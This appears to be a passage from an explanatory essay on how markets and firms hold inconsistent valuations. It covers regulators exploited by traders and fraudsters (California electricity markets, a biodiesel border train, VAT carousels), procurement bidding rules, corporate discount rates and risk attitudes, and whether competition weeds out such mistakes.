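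In *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), staff at the regulator FERC blamed the manipulation of California's markets partly on a shortage of power and partly on flawed market design and inconsistent rules. They thought attempts to manipulate a market without these problems would have failed.

### A train that never unloaded

In June 2010, a train full of biodiesel crossed the border between Canada and the United States 24 times in 13 days without unloading, as LAist's *Biofuel-carrying train earns fraudulent carbon credits for crossing US-Canada border* (2013) reports. American law requires fuel companies to supply a certain amount of renewable fuel each year. They prove compliance with credits, which they can also buy from one another. Importers of biodiesel could create new credits, and exporters had to cancel some.

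Wolf Street's *The Biofuel Subsidy Scams* (2012), which draws on an investigation by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, explains that an exporter could cancel cheap ethanol credits and keep the more valuable biodiesel ones. If the credit for a gallon of biodiesel sells for 50 cents and the ethanol credit for 5 cents, each round trip earns 45 cents a gallon, less the cost of the train, and the fuel is back in Canada, where it can be shipped again.

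The railway's emails recorded 1,984 car movements, for which it earned about $2.6 million, or roughly $1,300 each. Bioversel, the Canadian company behind the shipments, made several million dollars, according to UPI (2012). Biofuels Digest's *Canadian company that made millions under EPA loophole under investigation for fraud* reports that Bioversel and its American partner called the practice legal. The Canadian border agency and the US Environmental Protection Agency were investigating, but CBC said it had found no evidence that anyone had broken the law. These figures come from journalists and company emails, not from an official inquiry. Whether a change in the rules ended the trade is unclear.

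The biodiesel completed a true cycle because the rules treated two kinds of credit as interchangeable at the border, although they were not interchangeable in the market. Fuel companies paid for the credits and probably passed the cost on to drivers. The agency that wrote the rules lost no money, so the exploitation put no direct financial pressure on the only organisation that could correct the inconsistency.

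### Phones on a carousel

Carousel fraud against value-added tax (VAT) has cost governments far more. Businesses in the European Union charge VAT on domestic sales and reclaim the VAT they pay on purchases, but they charge none on sales to businesses in other member states.

Suppose that, when Britain was still in the EU and VAT was 20%, a British trader bought £1 million of mobile phones from Ireland without paying VAT. He sold them to a second British company for £1 million plus £200,000 in VAT, then disappeared with the tax. The second company sold the phones back to Ireland and reclaimed its £200,000. The phones were back where they started, and the tax office had refunded £200,000 that it never received.

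HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, estimated that such frauds cost it between £2 billion and £3 billion in 2005–06, when it collected about £73 billion in VAT. In June 2007, the government made business buyers of phones and computer chips account for the VAT themselves, so that sellers no longer received any tax to steal. Fraudsters elsewhere in Europe, and some in Britain, moved on to carbon emission permits, which they could send across a border in seconds. In December 2009, the police agency Europol estimated that EU governments had lost about €5 billion on permits in 18 months. Governments then changed the VAT rules for permits too.

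This is better described as theft than as a money pump, even though the phones go round in a circle. If every trader paid the tax they owed, the loop would cost the government nothing. The government lost money because it paid refunds to one company before it knew whether another had paid the tax, not because anyone offered it a series of trades that it was willing to accept.

### Paying a power station to run at a loss

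In 2013, a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million to settle a case about its bids in the Californian and Midwestern electricity markets. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how the bids worked. The subsidiary admitted these facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

A power station can't easily run below a certain output, so the company selling its power bids one price for producing that minimum and separate prices for anything more. If California's grid operator told a station to start and the market price was below the company's bid, the grid operator paid the difference. The rules allowed the company to bid up to twice the station's estimated costs for the minimum output.

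For one station, the subsidiary bid $8,199 for the first 91 megawatt-hours, or about $90 each. That was twice the estimated cost, at a time when market prices averaged $30 to $35. But it also offered further power at minus $30, so it would pay the operator to take it. If the station could produce another 100 megawatt-hours, all 191 would cost $5,199, or about $27 each, which looks cheaper than the market. The operator's software accepted bids of this kind.

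On the day of delivery, the subsidiary offered to sell the power above the station's minimum output at slightly more than the current market price. The operator therefore often told the station to cut back to its minimum, and the subsidiary bought back the rest of the power it had promised. The operator had chosen the station for its cheap power but received only the expensive minimum output.

| Two power stations, September 2010 to March 2011 | Amount |
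|---|---|
| Sales at market prices | $21.9 million |
| Fuel and operating costs | $29.5 million |
| Loss at market prices | $7.6 million |
| Extra payments from the operator | $34.6 million |
| Profit before rent | $27.0 million |

In October 2010, staff sent executives a projection that the strategy could earn $1.5 billion to $2.0 billion by 2018, after rent and other costs, if used at all the company's Californian power stations.

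The only cycle here was in the further power, which the subsidiary sold and then bought back, as other traders had done with reserves. The subsidiary delivered the minimum output, so the operator received that electricity but paid far too much for it.

### A cheap bid that costs more

The operator's mistake was to choose a power station on the price of its whole output and then pay mostly for the minimum. Many public buyers do something similar when they buy construction work. Bolotnyy and Vasserman explain in *Scaling Auctions as Insurance* that Massachusetts and 40 other American states ask contractors for a price per unit of each material or task. The state multiplies these prices by its own estimates of the quantities and gives the job to the contractor with the lowest total, but it pays for the quantities the contractor actually uses.

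Suppose a council wants to repair a bridge and estimates that the job will take 100 cubic metres of concrete and 100 hours of traffic control. An experienced contractor can see that it will really take 150 cubic metres and 50 hours. Every contractor pays £200 per cubic metre for concrete and £100 an hour for traffic control.

| Bid | Concrete, per cubic metre | Traffic control, per hour | Total on the council's estimates | What the council would pay |
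|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, at cost | £200 | £100 | £30,000 | £35,000 |
| Unbalanced | £290 | £5 | £29,500 | £43,750 |
| Unbalanced, from an equally informed rival | £230 | £10 | £24,000 | £35,000 |

If the council receives only the balanced bid and the first unbalanced one, it chooses the unbalanced bid to save £500 and ends up paying £8,750 more. If a second contractor also knows the true quantities, the two will undercut each other until the council pays no more than the work costs, though their prices will still look strange.

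The council isn't caught in a cycle, because it buys one repair and gets it. It loses money partly because it knows less than the contractor, which alone would not make it incoherent. But its rule also leads it to ignore useful evidence. A price of £5 an hour suggests the bidder expects to do very little traffic control, so a sensible council would check its own estimate before signing.

Susan Athey and Jonathan Levin's 2001 study found bidders using this kind of knowledge in US Forest Service timber auctions, where the government was the seller. Loggers offered a price for each species of tree, the Forest Service compared their bids using its own estimates of the volumes, and the winner paid for the timber it actually cut. Bidders tended to offer more for species that the Forest Service had overestimated. But they also had to outbid one another, and this competition seems to have returned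 most of the possible gain to the government, much as competition protected Laibson's naive consumer.

Unbalanced bids may also matter less than other problems with these contracts. In a 2014 study of highway paving in California, Patrick Bajari, Stephanie Houghton and Steven Tadelis found that the costs of changing the work after signing accounted for 7.5–14% of the winning bid, while skewed prices made much less difference. The costs of changes include disruption and disputes, and contractors allow for them when they bid.

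### Unbalanced bids as insurance

A contractor may submit unbalanced prices to reduce its risk, even if it knows no more than the buyer. Suppose the council's estimates are right on average, but the job could take either 50 or 150 cubic metres of concrete, while the 100 hours of traffic control are certain. If the contractor charges £50 above cost for each cubic metre of concrete, it will make either £2,500 or £7,500. If it instead charges cost for concrete and £50 above cost for each hour of traffic control, it will make £5,000 either way. Both bids come to £35,000 on the council's estimates.

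Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2023) found this pattern in Massachusetts bridge maintenance. Contractors bid less on items whose quantities were more uncertain, as firms that dislike risk should. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2023) reports that the study covered 440 bridge projects and that making the process more predictable could lower costs.

Microeconomic Insights' *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure* argues for sharing risk between contractors and the government, and holds that the practice can help taxpayers. A contractor that can protect itself from risk will accept a lower average profit, so it can bid less. If the state insisted on a single fixed price for the whole job, the contractor would have to pay for any extra concrete and would charge for taking that risk.

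Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora (2024), in *Optimal Scaling Auctions*, add that in their model, paying by the unit beats a single price only if the costs of the work are high enough. They also show that the weight a buyer gives to each item acts like a price, so changing the weights leads cautious bidders to shift their bids from some items to others. A buyer could use the weights to influence how bidders skew their prices.

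A state can coherently choose a bid one way and pay for the work another way if it has considered the alternatives and unit prices cost it less on average, even though some individual contracts look absurd.

### How a losing bid can change the winner

Some procurement rules produce truly circular preferences. Buyers often give each bid points for price and quality, and many calculate the price points by comparing each bid with the cheapest one. Suppose a city gives up to 40 points for quality, and calculates the price points as

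60 × lowest price / bidder's price.

Three cleaning companies bid. Finch asks for £100,000 and gets 10 points for quality, Heron asks for £125,000 and gets 21, and Swan asks for £156,250 and gets 32.

| Bids received | Finch | Heron | Swan | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finch and Heron | 70 | 69 | – | Finch |
| Heron and Swan | – | 81 | 80 | Heron |
| Finch and Swan | 70 | – | 70.4 | Swan |
| All three | 70 | 69 | 70.4 | Swan |

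The city prefers Finch to Heron, Heron to Swan, and Swan to Finch. These preferences are circular, like the manufacturer's among its suppliers of castings. If only Heron and Swan bid, Heron wins. If Finch also bids, Swan wins, and the city pays £31,250 more because of a bid it rejects.

Finch's low price reduces everyone else's price points. Heron loses 12 points and Swan loses only 9.6, because Swan had fewer price points to start with. Swan would therefore benefit if a friendly company submitted a cheap, poor-quality bid that didn't win.

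But nobody can run the manufacturer's money pump on the city, because the city awards the contract once and procurement law generally stops it from exchanging the winner for another bidder afterwards. The city can still lose when the bids come in.

Niels Stilger, Jan Siderius and Erik van Raaij compared dozens of scoring formulas in a 2017 article on European procurement. The formulas differ in how they reward a low price, so the same bids can produce different winners. Reversals like the one above can also occur, but only if the formula scores each bid against the others rather than on its own.

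The city could avoid the problem by deciding in advance what each quality point is worth. If a point is worth £2,500, the city can subtract that amount from a bidder's price for every point the bidder earns. Finch's adjusted price is then £75,000, Heron's is £72,500 and Swan's is £76,250. Heron wins, and would still win if either of the other bidders dropped out. Portugal's public contracts code of 2008 moved in this direction by barring authorities from using information about other bids to score a bid.

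This solution requires the city to say how much extra it would pay for better cleaning. A relative formula lets it avoid the question, and officials who disagree about the answer may prefer that.

### One rule at a time

Few of the other buyers tried to put a consistent value on what they were buying.

| Case | Did it complete a cycle? | Amount | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular electricity schedules, 1998–2002 | Yes | Up to $21.5 million | A ban in 2004 and a further rule proposed in 2012 |
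| Reserves sold and bought back, 1999–2002 | Yes, with some risk | About $60 million | A planned limit on buy-back prices |
| Biodiesel train, 2010 | Yes | Several million dollars | Investigations |
| VAT carousels | Yes, but a trader had to evade tax | £2–3 billion in Britain in 2005–06 | New rules for each type of goods |
| JPMorgan's power stations, 2010–2012 | Partly | $125 million in alleged unjust profits | Five rule changes and a penalty |
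| Unbalanced construction bids | No | Disputed | Mostly tolerated |
| Relative scoring | No, because the buyer chooses only once | Varies | Separate scoring of each bid in some places |

Changing one rule at a time can work if the trick depends on that rule alone. The ban on collecting money for cancelled exports took a day and seems to have worked completely. Changing single rules was much less effective against JPMorgan's subsidiary. FERC counted 12 strategies, ten of which the subsidiary began while under investigation. Grid operators in California and the Midwest asked for five rule changes in 2011 and 2012 because of its bidding. The changes blocked particular kinds of bid, but operators still promised to cover a station's bid when market prices fell short, which left other ways to exploit that promise.

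With a general ban, rule-makers don't have to predict each trick. California's market rules already covered "gaming", which they defined as taking unfair advantage of the rules at the expense of efficiency and consumers. When the regulator used this definition against traders in 2003, they objected that it was too vague to show which trades were forbidden. Supporters of the regulator replied that nobody could list every trick in advance. FERC (2003) agreed with the supporters and held that the traders had had fair warning.

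Such a ban makes it illegal to profit from the inconsistency but doesn't remove it, so someone has to monitor trading. Eight years after the regulator accepted the ban on circular schedules, the California operator's *Amendments to California ISO FERC Electric Tariff to Enable Settlement Rule* (CAISO, 2012) asked for a rule to cancel the revenue from them. CAISO (2012) had concluded that the rule didn't need to define a circular schedule. It would depend on where the power started and finished, regardless of the trader's intent. This comes closer to a consistent valuation, because a schedule that begins and ends in the same place moves no power and should earn nothing.

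American highway agencies deal with unbalanced bids case by case. Federal rules require a state to justify in writing any decision to accept or reject a bid with obviously unbalanced prices. The requirement gives officials a reason to recheck their estimates, but they can still accept the bid.

### Losses that would close a firm

Public buyers can also recover money from those who exploit them. JPMorgan's subsidiary had to give up $125 million in alleged profits and pay a $285 million penalty. In the Los Angeles Times' *JPMorgan settles energy market rigging case for $410 million*, a consumer advocate said this felt like "the cost of doing business". The grid operator's head of market monitoring disagreed. The total was more than three times the alleged profits, but whether that deters others depends on how often they expect to be caught.

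The regulator also let the operator reclaim earlier overpayments. The formula for topping up power stations' income was flawed from April 2009 to March 2011, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013). CAISO puts the overpayments at $52 million, of which about $35 million went to JPMorgan.

A private firm would have found it much harder to recover its money from someone who had accepted its published prices. The betting firm with two desks, for example, can't fine a customer for buying both tickets. A state has less need to become consistent if it can make exploitation an offence after noticing it.

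A public body can also survive exploitation for longer than a private firm can. Britain lost roughly 3–4% of its VAT revenue to carousel fraud in 2005–06, and a supermarket with a profit margin of 3% couldn't have survived a similar loss for long. The government could borrow or raise other taxes, and it had no competitor to replace it. California's grid operator passed its costs on to the companies that distribute electricity, which had no other grid to use. Such organisations can lose money to exploitation for years without going out of business, so any improvement has to come from officials who notice the loss and have the authority to change the rules.

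## Do firms apply one attitude to risk and time across their investments?

Large companies mostly don't apply one attitude to risk and time across their investments. They commonly require the same return from all their projects, although some are much riskier than others, and employees of the same company can put very different values on the same gamble. Outsiders seldom get the chance to profit from these inconsistencies, because a company can choose which projects to fund and whom to trade with. The clearest exceptions are people who sell the company a business and, if it is an insurer, its customers. California's grid operator lost money to traders because, unlike these companies, it had to deal with anyone who met its rules.

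A company with a consistent attitude to risk will usually need several discount rates, because investors who dislike risk want a higher return from a risky project than from a safe one. A discount rate is the yearly return a company requires before it will invest. At a rate of 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 today. The company's valuations conflict if it applies the same rate to projects with different risks, or different rates to projects that are equally risky.

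### What is the right to wait worth?

Nau and McCardle give an example in which market prices should determine how a company values an investment. Taking their figures as millions of dollars, a company can build a plant now for $104 million. In a year the plant will return $180 million if conditions are good and $60 million if they are bad, and the managers think the two are equally likely. Or the company can buy a licence that lets it wait a year to see the conditions before deciding. Building then costs $112.32 million, because the price rises by the risk-free interest rate of 8%. The company would build only in good conditions, for a gain of $67.68 million.

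To value the licence, the managers look for a traded security with similar risk. They find a share that costs $20 and will be worth $36 in good conditions and $12 in bad ones. It will be worth $24 on average, a return of 20%. Like the plant, it is worth three times as much in good conditions as in bad, so the managers also use 20% to discount the plant's returns, which average $120 million. The plant is therefore worth $100 million today, $4 million less than it costs.

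If they also discount the licence's average payoff of $33.84 million at 20%, they value it at $28.20 million. But the company can get the same payoff in the market for $25.07 million, by borrowing $31.33 million and buying 2.82 million shares.

| Millions of dollars | Today | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.82 million shares | −56.40 | 101.52 | 33.84 |
| Loan at 8% | +31.33 | −33.84 | −33.84 |
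| Total | −25.07 | 67.68 | 0 |

The number of shares is the difference between the licence's two payoffs, 67.68, divided by the difference between the share's two payoffs, 24. The loan has to be sized so that its repayment equals the shares' value in bad conditions.

The managers went wrong because the licence is riskier than the plant. The plant still returns something in bad conditions, while the licence returns nothing. The discount rate that matches the licence's market value is 35%, but one can value the licence without finding that rate by using risk-neutral probabilities. The share's price implies a 40% risk-neutral probability of good conditions, and 40% of $67.68 million, discounted at 8%, is $25.07 million.

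A more cautious company would hold fewer of the shares but should put the same value on the licence. Nau and McCardle calculate that a decision-maker with a certain degree of caution would hold 3.38 million shares without the licence. If she buys it, she can sell 2.82 million of them and face the same risks as before. A bolder decision-maker would start with more shares and sell the same number.

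### Who could profit from the difference?

Suppose the managers would pay $28 million for a contract with the licence's payoffs. A bank could sell it to them at that price, spend $25.07 million on the shares and the loan, and keep $2.93 million without risk. If the managers refused a licence priced at $24 million, they would pass up a sure gain of $1.07 million, since they could buy it and sell the same payoffs in the market for $25.07 million.

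Usually nobody can do what the bank does. The company may never ask for such a contract, and Nau and McCardle point out that a perfectly matching security generally won't exist. Suppose that in good conditions, when the share is worth $36, the plant might return either $180 million or $120 million. The licence would then pay either $67.68 million or $7.68 million, and the share's price would establish only that the licence is worth between $2.84 million and $25.07 million. No trader could make a riskless profit from a company that chose a value in that range. For many decisions, no relevant security exists.

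The company's shareholders bear the cost of a bad valuation. They can sell their shares or change the rest of their portfolios, but neither changes which plants the company builds.

### One oil venture, two values

Employees of the same company can disagree about a gamble even when they agree on the odds. In *An Examination of Risk Propensities in an Organizational Context*, Walls surveyed staff at BP Exploration, which spent about $300 million a year looking for oil and gas. He described ten possible drilling ventures, with their probabilities and payoffs, and 36 employees said how large a share of each they would recommend to senior management.

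From each answer, Walls estimated a coefficient of risk aversion, c. A person with this coefficient values a venture with two possible outcomes at

V = −(1/c) ln(p₁e^(−cx₁) + p₂e^(−cx₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are the outcomes in millions of dollars and p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities. As c approaches zero, V approaches the average outcome. The employees' coefficients ranged from 0.12 to 0.42.

One venture had an equal chance of gaining $4.2 million and losing $1.4 million, an average gain of $1.4 million. By the formula, the least cautious employee would value it at about $940,000 and the most cautious at about $35,000. If both could trade for the company, an outsider could buy the venture from one for $100,000 and sell it to the other for $900,000, as with the betting firm's two desks. In practice, employees only make recommendations, so the company is more likely to miss good ventures that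 cautious employees never propose than to lose money this way.

In a 1966 study that Walls summarises, Ralph Swalm found that lower-level managers were typically more cautious than top managers. Their attitudes to risk seemed to fit the sums they personally dealt with better than the company's finances, and they readily admitted to choosing risks with their own careers in mind. At BP, the 19 staff members were also more cautious on average than the nine supervisors and seven managers, but these groups are too small for us to conclude much.

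Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that managers are too timid partly because they consider risks one at a time, like the professional traders who staked less when they saw every result. A company that takes on ten independent ventures like the one above gains $14 million on average and has only about a 5% chance of losing money overall. If ten managers each decline one, the company gives up a portfolio that its chief executive would probably have approved at once. *Personal ruin versus corporate profit* reports that in petroleum decisions, such attitudes lose the most value when the chance of success is low, as it often is in exploration.

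### Two underwriters, one customer

Insurance underwriters set prices directly, so when they disagree, customers are quoted different prices. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same case to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, as with prices of $9,500 and $16,700.

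These errors don't cancel out, because customers accept only the low prices, as the shop did when it gave the courier its remote parcels. Suppose covering a customer costs $13,100, rivals charge that amount, and the insurer's underwriters quote $9,500 half the time and $16,700 the other half. Customers who get the high quote go to a rival, and the insurer loses $3,600 on each customer who accepts the low one. Like the betting firm, the insurer could stop the losses just by raising all its prices.

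### Bold and cautious oil companies

Researchers can also estimate a whole company's attitude to risk from its spending. *Risk Propensity and Firm Performance*, a 1996 study by Walls and James Dyer, developed a method for petroleum companies, and Walls (2006), in *Financial risk-taking and performance*, applied it to the 50 largest American oil companies from 1983 to 2002. The method treats a company's exploration budget as the price it will pay for a gamble on oil, then calculates how cautious the company would have to be to pay exactly that, expressed as a risk tolerance in dollars. A company with a tolerance of $25 million is indifferent between taking and refusing a bet with equal chances of winning $25 million and losing $12.5 million.

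The companies' average risk tolerance was $15.4 million for projects in the United States and $26.0 million for projects abroad. Chevron's figures were $5 million and $29 million. A company with one attitude to risk should have the same tolerance for both, but Walls warns that the difference comes partly from the method. Foreign projects are generally larger and riskier, so any company that emphasises them will appear more tolerant.

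Larger companies can afford larger risks, so Walls also compared each company's tolerance with the level he would expect for its size.

| Risk tolerance, relative to the expected level | Average return on exploration and production assets | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 times | 8.2% | 84 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 times | 4.9% | 119 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 times | 4.7% | 201 |
| Half or less | 2.5% | 107 |

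Walls concludes that excessive caution reduced returns. The causation could also run the other way, since a company that has just found a large oilfield will report high returns and have more money to spend on exploration. A cautious company can also be coherent if its owners are willing to give up some profit for safety. The differences between colleagues at BP are better evidence of inconsistency, because they were judging the same ventures for the same owners.

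### One discount rate for every division

Surveys find that most companies use a single discount rate to value all their projects. Suppose a company requires an 8% return on every project. It can invest in a safe business or a risky one, each of which will earn an average of $1 million a year forever. Investors require a 6% return from the safe business and 10% from the risky one.

| | Rate investors require | Value to investors | Value to the company, at 8% |
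|---|---|---|---|
| Safe business | 6% | $16.7 million | $12.5 million |
| Risky business | 10% | $10.0 million | $12.5 million |

The company would consider it fair to swap the safe business for the risky one, and would lose $6.7 million in market value by doing so. It will also tend to invest too much in risky divisions and too little in safe ones.

In *The WACC Fallacy*, Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2015) looked for this pattern in American companies with divisions in different industries. (WACC, or weighted average cost of capital, is the average return that a company's lenders and shareholders require.) They measured risk by beta, which is how strongly an asset's value tends to move with the stock market, and compared each smaller division's beta with that of the company's largest division. Their data cover 1987 to 2007 and include about 23,000 yearly observations of smaller divisions.

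Smaller divisions invested more when they were riskier than their company's largest division, even after the researchers allowed for size, cash flow and growth opportunities. A typical difference in beta of 0.35 should change the required return by about 1.4 percentage points. That difference was associated with extra investment of about 0.6% of the division's assets a year, roughly a tenth of average investment. If companies had used the right discount rate for each division, the largest division's beta shouldn't have affected investment in the smaller ones.

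A buyer that values a risky business at its own low discount rate will offer too much for it, and the seller keeps the difference. Krüger and colleagues examined 6,366 acquisitions outside the buyer's own industry. When the target's industry was riskier than the buyer's, the buyer's shares did worse around the announcement, by about 0.8% of the buyer's value. That is about $16 million per deal, or 8% of the average price. In 627 deals between listed companies, the corresponding loss was about 9% of the target's value.

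These estimates assume that investors judged the deals without making the same mistake. If the estimates are right, sellers gained a lot from buyers' inconsistent valuations. But each seller gained only once and had no reason to explain the error.

### Discount rates that stay put

Companies are also slow to change their required returns. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected the costs of capital and required returns that managers gave in conference calls with investors between 2002 and 2021. Their team read 74,000 paragraphs and found usable figures for about 2,500 companies in 20 countries. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9–9.5% and its required return at 15%.

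When a company's estimate of its cost of capital changed, its discount rate didn't respond, on average, over periods of less than two years. Over three to four years, a rise of one percentage point in the estimate came with a rise of only 0.25 points in the discount rate. The response came close to one-for-one only after more than ten years.

Managers were aware of the change. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) find that most companies revise their estimated cost of capital every year but leave their discount rate where it is. On average, the discount rate is about three percentage points above the cost of capital. Part of this gap covers head-office costs that managers leave out of their project calculations, but a smaller gap remains at companies that include them.

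A margin of this kind makes a company less patient, even if its managers don't intend it to. Discounted at 9% a year, $100 is worth $92 today if it arrives in one year and $18 if it arrives in 20. At 15%, the values are $87 and $6. The higher rate reduces the value of the early payment by about 5% and the late one by two-thirds, even if the late payment is no riskier.

The average gap between American companies' discount rates and their cost of capital grew by about 2.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2021, because discount rates fell less than the cost of capital. Gormsen and Huber found that when this gap grew by one percentage point at a company, the company's investment rate was 0.8 percentage points lower over the following year.

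Competition seems to limit how far companies set their required returns above their cost of capital. Companies with little market power haven't substantially widened this gap since 2002, while those with more power have. A company in a competitive industry can't earn unusually high returns for long, so if it required returns far above its cost of capital, it would have few projects to approve. A company with market power can turn down a project that would return 10% when its capital costs 7%, and its rivals may be unable to take the project instead.

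### Paying more and holding on longer

A coherent company ignores sunk costs, which it has already paid and can't recover. Testing whether companies do this is difficult because a buyer that pays more for a business probably also expects more from it.

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) avoids this problem by studying acquisitions in which the buyer agrees to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. Suppose the buyer promises one million shares when they trade at $100. If a rise in the stock market lifts its share price by 8.5% before the deal closes, the cost rises from $100 million to $108.5 million. The buyer still hands over the same fraction of itself, and the market's rise gives it no specific information about the business it is buying.

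Guenzel's final sample had 558 observations of acquisitions between 1980 and 2016, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Guenzel compared deals from the same year whose costs had changed by different amounts. A cost increase equal to the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles reduced the resale rate of the acquired businesses by 8–9%. Market movements after closing made no difference, nor did movements before closing when the deal fixed the price in dollars. The effect therefore seems to come from what the buyer paid.

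It also weakened by 30–50% after the chief executive who made the acquisition left. Guenzel couldn't measure precisely how much money companies lose by keeping the business. Another owner might run it better, but can't profit from the company's delay in selling because the business isn't for sale.

### When apparent inconsistency is reasonable

Some of these companies may have good reasons for what they do. Owners may prefer a crude rule to one that managers can bend to serve their own interests. If a company sets a separate discount rate for each division, every division head has a reason to argue that her projects are unusually safe. Many managers told investors that a stable rate prevents empire building, in which executives expand the company for their own benefit. A rate that looks too high may be a sensible precaution against optimistic forecasts.

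Limits on borrowing can also change a company's attitude to risk. Suppose a company has $20 million in cash and can't quickly raise more. A project with equal chances of gaining $30 million and losing $15 million could leave it unable to pay its staff, so it declines. A year later, with $100 million in cash, it accepts a similar project. Its aims haven't changed, but a loss would now do less damage. Dai, Giroud and colleagues, in *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, show that a company facing costly outside finance should consider a division's risk as well as its productivity when it allocates money.

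Even holding on to a failing business can make sense. Suppose a mine will lose £5 million this year and has an equal chance of being worth £60 million or nothing next year. Reopening it after a closure would cost £40 million. Ignoring interest, keeping it open is worth £25 million on average, and closing it only £10 million. If reopening were free, closing it would be the better choice, worth £30 million on average. In *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, O'Brien and Folta (2009) found that companies behave this way, with uncertainty discouraging them from leaving an industry only when the sunk costs of entering and leaving were sizeable.

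Not all of these defences make the company coherent. In the model from *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment*, managers always close a declining business too late, because they have no claim on the money that closure would release. They pursue their own interests consistently, but the company still wastes capital. Similarly, a cautious employee at BP may be sensibly protecting his career while the company puts two different values on the same oil venture.

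### How to tell a mistake from a good reason

One test is to change something that a coherent company would ignore, such as a cost it has already paid. The mine's owner should care about the cost of reopening because it lies in the future. But Guenzel's buyers responded to a past cost, so the value of keeping their options open doesn't explain their behaviour.

A second test is whether the pattern weakens when its proposed cause does. If a shortage of finance made companies hold on to expensive acquisitions, this tendency should be strongest in companies that struggle to raise money. Guenzel found the opposite. Krüger and colleagues found no relation between a company's financial constraints and how much a division's relative risk affected its investment.

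Self-interest is harder to rule out in that case. The effect was weaker when the chief executive owned more than 1% of the company. This could mean that chief executives with larger stakes think harder about discount rates, or that they avoid risky divisions because much of their own wealth is in the company. The estimates were also more precise for divisions safer than the largest one, which would fit managers of a powerful main division using its high rate to keep money away from the others.

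The effect was weaker where a single rate would cause larger errors, such as in companies whose divisions differed greatly in risk. It was also strongest before 1997, which may reflect better financial training since then. Both findings suggest that managers use one rate partly because using several would take more effort. But a buyer that stands to lose $16 million on an acquisition could pay for a good deal of analysis, so saving effort seems a poor reason to use one rate in that case.

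Underwriters offer a cleaner test, because an insurer can give identical cases to people with the same job and incentives. Career concerns might explain why they all charge too much, but not why one charges $9,500 and another $16,700 for the same case.

A company with many divisions could run an experiment to test whether they should share a discount rate. It could randomly assign half of them rates that match their individual risks and leave the rest on the common rate. If the first group's investments did better by more than the new system cost to run, the common rate was a mistake. If division heads mostly succeeded in negotiating lower rates, the company was right to keep a single rate.

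## Do costly inconsistencies disappear through learning, imitation or business failure?

Costly inconsistencies do disappear, but seldom through business failure. A firm is more likely to correct a particular mistake because someone has measured it or because a rival has done conspicuously well without it. Baseball clubs changed what they paid players for within a season of the publication of a best-selling book on the subject, but American football coaches took more than a decade to act on a published estimate of a mistake that was losing them games. Business failure takes even longer when the mistake causes only small losses, and it destroys a firm's good habits along with its bad ones.

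### Survivors need only be good enough

The idea that competition produces rational-looking firms, whatever their managers intend, owes much to *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950). Alchian argued that nobody facing an uncertain future can simply maximise profit, because each action leads to a range of possible profits. But firms that make profits still survive, while those that make losses disappear. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving, even though none of the travellers planned their route.

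The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer says in a survey that they haven't changed their workforce. Firms that happen to use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive. The industry ends up using less labour per machine, as textbooks predict, even if no manager made that adjustment.

In 1953 Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profit. Businesses might act from habit or by chance, he wrote, but those whose behaviour happens to match informed profit maximisation will prosper and expand. The others will shrink unless outsiders keep giving them money.

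Alchian's claim is much milder, as *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out. To survive, a firm needs only a positive profit, which requires beating its actual competitors, not perfect ones. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," Alchian wrote. If every supermarket chain charges the same price for a product in all its stores, no chain will fail for doing so.

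Some surviving firms are also just lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins. Each pair tosses once a second, eight hours a day, until the player who won the first toss loses the lead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and about a dozen after a thousand. We therefore can't infer much about a firm's methods from a century in business unless we know how many firms started.

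### What has to be true for selection to work

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Winter (1964) built simple models of an industry in which firms compete and evolve, to examine when Friedman's conclusion would hold. He later recalled, in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), that the result depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. Hodgson (1994) writes in *Optimisation and Evolution* that Winter's critique never became as well known as Friedman's argument.

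For selection to work, firms have to keep behaving in the way that made them profitable. If a shop sets its prices by rolling dice every month, a good January makes it richer but doesn't improve its prices in February. Friedman allowed for behaviour driven by chance, but selection can't spread behaviour that doesn't last. Winter and Richard Nelson found this stability in routines, the standard procedures large firms use to set prices and output without working out the best choice each time. But when conditions change, a firm may keep following a routine that is no longer profitable.

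A successful routine must also spread, either because its owner expands or because others copy it. Copying can be hard. *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm* (2004), which Winter first circulated in 1968, compares a production method to a cake recipe. An instruction such as "stir until thick" is easier to teach in person than to write out in full. A profitable bakery can train staff for a second shop, but a rival with only the list of ingredients may not be able to make the cake.

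Profits and losses also go to whole firms rather than to the separate ideas and plans inside them, as *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) stresses. Suppose one grocery chain saves 3% of its revenue through better warehouses and loses 1.6% by charging the same price everywhere. It will outgrow a chain with ordinary warehouses and perfect prices, and its pricing mistake will spread to every store it opens. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a harmful trait spreads along with a useful one.

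Even prolonged competition among firms can select only the best method that someone has tried. Alchian compared a manager who learns by trial and error to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of its own rock, but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound.

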